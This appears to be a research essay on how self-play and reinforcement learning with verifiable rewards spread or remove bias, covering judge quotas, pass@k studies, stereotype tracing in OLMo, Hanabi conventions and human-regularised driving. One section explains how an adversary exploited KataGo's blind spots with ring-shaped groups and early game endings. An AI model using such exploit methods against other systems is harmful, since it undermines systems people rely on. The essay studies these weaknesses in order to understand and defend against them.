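Once someone has chosen a target, part of the job is easy to automate. From 700 biographies of women and 300 of men, a program aiming for an equal split would keep 300 of each. If the target were a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women, it would keep all 700 biographies of women and 78 of men. Because the program recalculates the numbers every round, it does not overshoot as a fixed preference does. Yi and her colleagues used a similar quota, keeping the best 10% of images for each digit separately so that the easy digits would not dominate the data. They note that their checker probably still rejected the harder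 varieties. Similarly, a quota for male nurses would not prevent a judge from keeping only their most conventional biographies.

If the norm is equal treatment, a developer can test the judge before training anything by comparing its scores on pairs of biographies that differ only in the gendered words. A consistent difference is a bias under this norm, and the developer can use the ratio of the two versions' acceptance rates to predict its effect on the next model. Pairs of texts in two dialects, like those Hofmann and colleagues used, would extend the test to a less visible bias. If the target is a fact about the world, measured outcomes such as biopsy results can show whether the judge is wrong.

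Using several judges helps if their biases differ. Language models trained on similar text may share a stereotype, and a majority vote would then confirm it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* similarly warns that its own shared reference could impose a bias if most of the institutions shared it.

It is harder to show that a model has not picked up its judge's bias. A low score on a bias test is weak evidence, because the model might have scored even lower with a different judge. Højmark and colleagues' idea of comparing two copies of a model with opposite influences suggests a better experiment. A model writes a large pool of biographies. For the first copy, the judge scores each biography as written. For the second, the judge scores a version with the gendered words swapped, but the copy still trains on the original. This reverses any preference that depends on those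 words and leaves the judge otherwise the same. Both copies train on the same number of biographies, and a third trains on a random selection.

If the judge favours texts about female nurses by two to one and the pool is 70% women, the reweighting formula predicts that the first copy will write about women 82% of the time and the second 54%. Even a ratio of 55 to 45 should separate the copies by about 8 points after one round. With 4,800 new biographies from each copy, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, but results may also vary between training runs, so the experiment would need several. A difference close to zero, with a margin that narrow, would be good evidence that a safeguard such as a quota had kept the bias from affecting the share of women.

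The comparison should also include tasks unlike the training data, such as recommending candidates for a job, since a bias could appear there even if it is absent from biographies. The original judge should not score the results. Swapping words leaves indirect signs of gender in place, so a preference for those signs would affect both copies equally and go unnoticed. Comparing the first copy with the one trained on a random selection could reveal this preference, but the comparison would also reflect everything else the judge had changed.

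## Whether self-play starts free of human bias and what errors it adds

A checker can only choose among the answers or moves that a model produces, so the result of self-play depends partly on where the model starts. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but the language models in the self-play experiments had all learned from human text first and may have inherited its biases.

### What reinforcement learning changes

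Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method closely related to self-play. A model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Absolute Zero trains its solver the same way, but RLVR problems usually come from existing collections.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve anything new. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

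pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 11% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% with 256 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them,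 so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

The base model also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. On this evidence, RLVR acts much like sharpening with a checker. It makes correct answers more common, but it can lose the rare approaches that some problems need.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, traced the effect to particular training data. They trained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two sets used different styles of code and the third used ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, and each model quickly converged on one format and largely dropped the others.

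The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. In one model with 150 million parameters, one format started with 28% of the answers and another with 62%, but the first became dominant. It was also more accurate. The researchers then doubled the amount of the second format in the pre-training data. The new model started with a similar mix of answers, but this time the second format became dominant, and the model ended up worse at mathematics. Models with a billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language, in one case even though it had been their rarest format.

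A reward can therefore make a minority format more common, but which format became dominant also depended on the pre-training data and the size of the model, as expected if the model partly determines the level at which a bias settles. The choice of format is harmless in itself, but a social bias could spread with it. If solutions in the dominant format usually called engineers "he", the model might do so more often after training, even though the reward depended only on the mathematics.

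Later work disputes the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve others, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model learns to solve new ones.

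*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex skills out of steps a model can already perform. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so the full solution is only technically within its range before training. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time.

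Other papers try to reconcile the two positions. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models rely on features they learned in pre-training and change them very little, so they improve mainly on problems that were already easy. They can learn harder problems, but they forget some easy ones in the process. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Yue and colleagues also tested models much weaker than the best current ones, so their results do not set a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

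*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. If social associations behave the same way, an inherited stereotype that doesn't affect the reward would probably survive training.

### Social bias before and after training

No published study appears to have measured a language model's social bias before and after self-play. The closest evidence comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested hundreds of saved versions of open models. One of the models, OLMo 2 1B, went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) at the end of its training. The table shows how often it preferred the more stereotypical sentence on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs.

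| Stage of training | All pairs | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| After 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% |
| Just before RLVR | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| After RLVR | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% |

The model acquired most of its measured bias very early, while it was still learning basic language. The overall change during RLVR was four sentence pairs out of 1,677. Yahia and colleagues also found that the model's preferences tended to follow how often the words in each pair appeared together in its pre-training text.

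They copied internal activations from base models into their fully trained versions, and vice versa. The copied activations had almost the same effect on stereotypical preferences as the model's own, so later training had largely kept the original representations. But it did change the strength of some preferences, with stereotypes about professions becoming 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

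These results suggest that a reward for correct mathematics leaves stereotypes roughly unchanged. They do not show what would happen if a model played against itself in conversation or negotiation, where a stereotype might affect who wins. The test also compares the probabilities of fixed sentences, so a model could treat people differently in conversation without its score changing.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases, which are departures from logical or rational decision-making. According to Yahia and colleagues, it also identified pre-training as the main source. It compared the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning, so it does not show how self-play affects bias either. Researchers could do a first test with fairly few resources by running existing bias tests on a model before and after training it with a method such as Absolute Zero or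 SPIRAL.

### Blind spots in Go programs

A program that starts from random play inherits no human habits, but it can develop weaknesses of its own. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a serious one in KataGo, which learned through self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent in games against fixed versions of KataGo, and it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play Go well.

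The table shows how often the adversary won. "Simulations" means the number of possible continuations KataGo explored before each move. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

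Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

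KataGo has this weakness because it trained against copies of itself. Both players in a training game choose moves that KataGo rates highly, so positions reached only through moves it rates poorly almost never occur, and training has little chance to correct the forecasts for them. Suppose that in one training position in a million, KataGo forecasts +0.98, a 99% chance of winning, but always loses (−1). The squared error is 1.98², about 3.9, which adds only 0.000004 to the average error that training minimizes. An opponent that aims for such positions can make them occur in almost every game.

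Exploring more continuations helps, as the table shows, but the search still relies on the network's mistaken forecasts. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has far too many positions for a real program to reach that strategy.

This is a statistical bias, like a missing group in a set of biographies, except that the training loop created the gap. An earlier adversary instead tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon under the literal scoring rules used in computer Go. That weakness was easier to fix, and after a hand-written rule limited when KataGo could end the game, this adversary won none of 1,000 games.

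KataGo's developers responded to the ring-shaped attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined other defences, which also helped only partly. The adversary needed more computation for each win than before, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make the attack impractical.

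Self-play still works well in ordinary games, where KataGo easily beats people, but a program with a high average score can make large errors in situations it rarely creates for itself. Language models may have a similar problem. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained models to negotiate with copies of themselves. The models improved greatly when the two sides shared some or all of their goals. When the goals were strictly opposed, they hardly improved and tended to overfit.

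### Conventions that people do not share

Cooperation creates a different problem, because several solutions may work equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, but only if other drivers do the same. A program that practises only with copies of itself cannot learn which solution people use.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Players often agree that a hint has an extra meaning. Telling someone that a card is red might mean "play it now" or "keep it for later", and either convention can work if both players know it. Suppose a game requires five such choices, each with two equally good options. Self-play could settle on any of the 32 combinations and score equally well, but only one would match a particular group's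 habits.

Models can also sound human without sharing people's language conventions. The negotiation study cites earlier work in which models that started from human language gradually drifted away from language people could interpret.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, report that self-play agents developed consistent conventions in Hanabi and Diplomacy that worked poorly with people. In Diplomacy, a board game in which players compete for territory but also need one another's support, researchers built programs that coordinated better with human partners by using human-regularised play. They trained each program to win, but penalised it for straying too far from a model of how people play.

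A single decision shows how this penalty works. Let τ(a) be the probability that the model of human behaviour gives to action a, r(a) the reward for that action, and λ the strength of the penalty. With the form of penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues use, the best probability for the program to give to each action is

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (μ − r(a)),

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

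If all actions earn the same reward, π(a) equals τ(a), so the program copies the human habit exactly, however weak the penalty. If one action is clearly better, the reward can override the habit. Suppose people choose an action with a reward of 0 in 90% of cases and one with a reward of 1 in the rest. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses the worse action only about 9% of the time. Human data therefore has the most influence when actions earn similar rewards.

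### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data a driving program needs. The program earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward doesn't require driving at a normal speed or giving way, and the program could in principle reach its destination in reverse.

Researchers first trained a model to imitate a small sample of recorded driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then trained a driving program through self-play, with a penalty for driving differently from that model. Self-play supplied the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, and the whole process took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

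The table shows the results in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counts only if the program was at fault.

| Training | Recorded driving | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
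| Self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving recordings cut the program's at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The program also left the road more often than without them, which offsets part of the gain.

The human-regularised program's remaining collisions were less severe. Of these, 2% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for the program trained without human data. The human-regularised program also kept a greater distance from other cars, cut in less and gave way at junctions. It took 64 time steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the other program, which tended to rush to its destination and swerve around other cars.

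The human-regularised program drove substantially better than the model it was trained to stay close to. Self-play therefore corrected at least some of that model's mistakes while keeping habits that helped it fit in with traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not yet understand exactly how this happens.

Programs that trained against recorded human traffic instead of copies of themselves had a different problem. Their at-fault collision rate was 0.2% to 0.3% with recorded traffic but 0.8% to 1.2% with copies of themselves. Programs seem to adapt to whatever partners they train with.

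The experiment has several limits. The recorded cars could not react, so the tests provide little evidence of how real drivers would respond to the program. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Even the version without human driving data started from road maps, positions and destinations taken from real recordings. The imitation data also came only from the self-driving car in each scene, whose path the researchers treat as human driving.

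Human information can enter through the reward instead, when designers build people's knowledge of good driving into it. For example, GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system, learned cautious and natural-looking driving, but according to Cornelisse and colleagues it needed nine individually tuned reward terms. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that adapts to a new city by practising on the city's maps, without recordings of people driving there. Maps can show the layout of a junction, but probably not how readily local drivers give way.

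### Which human habits to keep

Self-play is well suited to removing human errors, meaning habits that lower the score no matter who the other players are, as some traditional Go moves presumably do. Other habits are useful information because they raise the score when other people share them, like driving on the local side of the road. An agent trained by self-play without human data can lack this information and still get a perfect score against copies of itself.

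Stereotypes often have no effect on the reward, so the formula for human-regularised play preserves them for the same reason that it preserves conventions. Suppose the drivers in the 30 minutes of recordings gave way less readily to cyclists than to cars. Unless this caused collisions, the program would probably learn it along with the general habit of giving way. Adding a little human data can therefore bring back a bias that self-play starting from random play would have avoided.

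Researchers could separate these cases by editing one habit at a time in the human data. In the driving example, they would train one program without recordings, one with the original recordings, one with recordings edited so that drivers treat cyclists and cars alike, and one with recordings edited so that drivers give way less often to everyone. All four would then drive in a simulator alongside people who supplied none of the data.

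If the fourth program had more collisions than the one trained on the original recordings, the task would require information about giving way. If treating cyclists and cars alike made no difference to safety, the developer could remove the unequal treatment without a drawback. The researchers would need about 1,100 drives per program to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 2.1% and 0.7%. Detecting smaller effects would require many more drives or a more sensitive measure, such as how often people had to brake suddenly.

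The same design would work for negotiation between language models and people. Researchers could train one model with the original human dialogues as its reference and another with the same dialogues but with the names and pronouns swapped, then compare the deals each model offered to men and women. They could not include a version without human data, because the models need human text to learn the language, but they could measure each model's bias before and after self-play.

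Treating men and women equally might lower the model's score, as it might for an agent rewarded by biased customer ratings. The experiment would then show how much the score drops, and the developer would have to decide whether to accept that drop.
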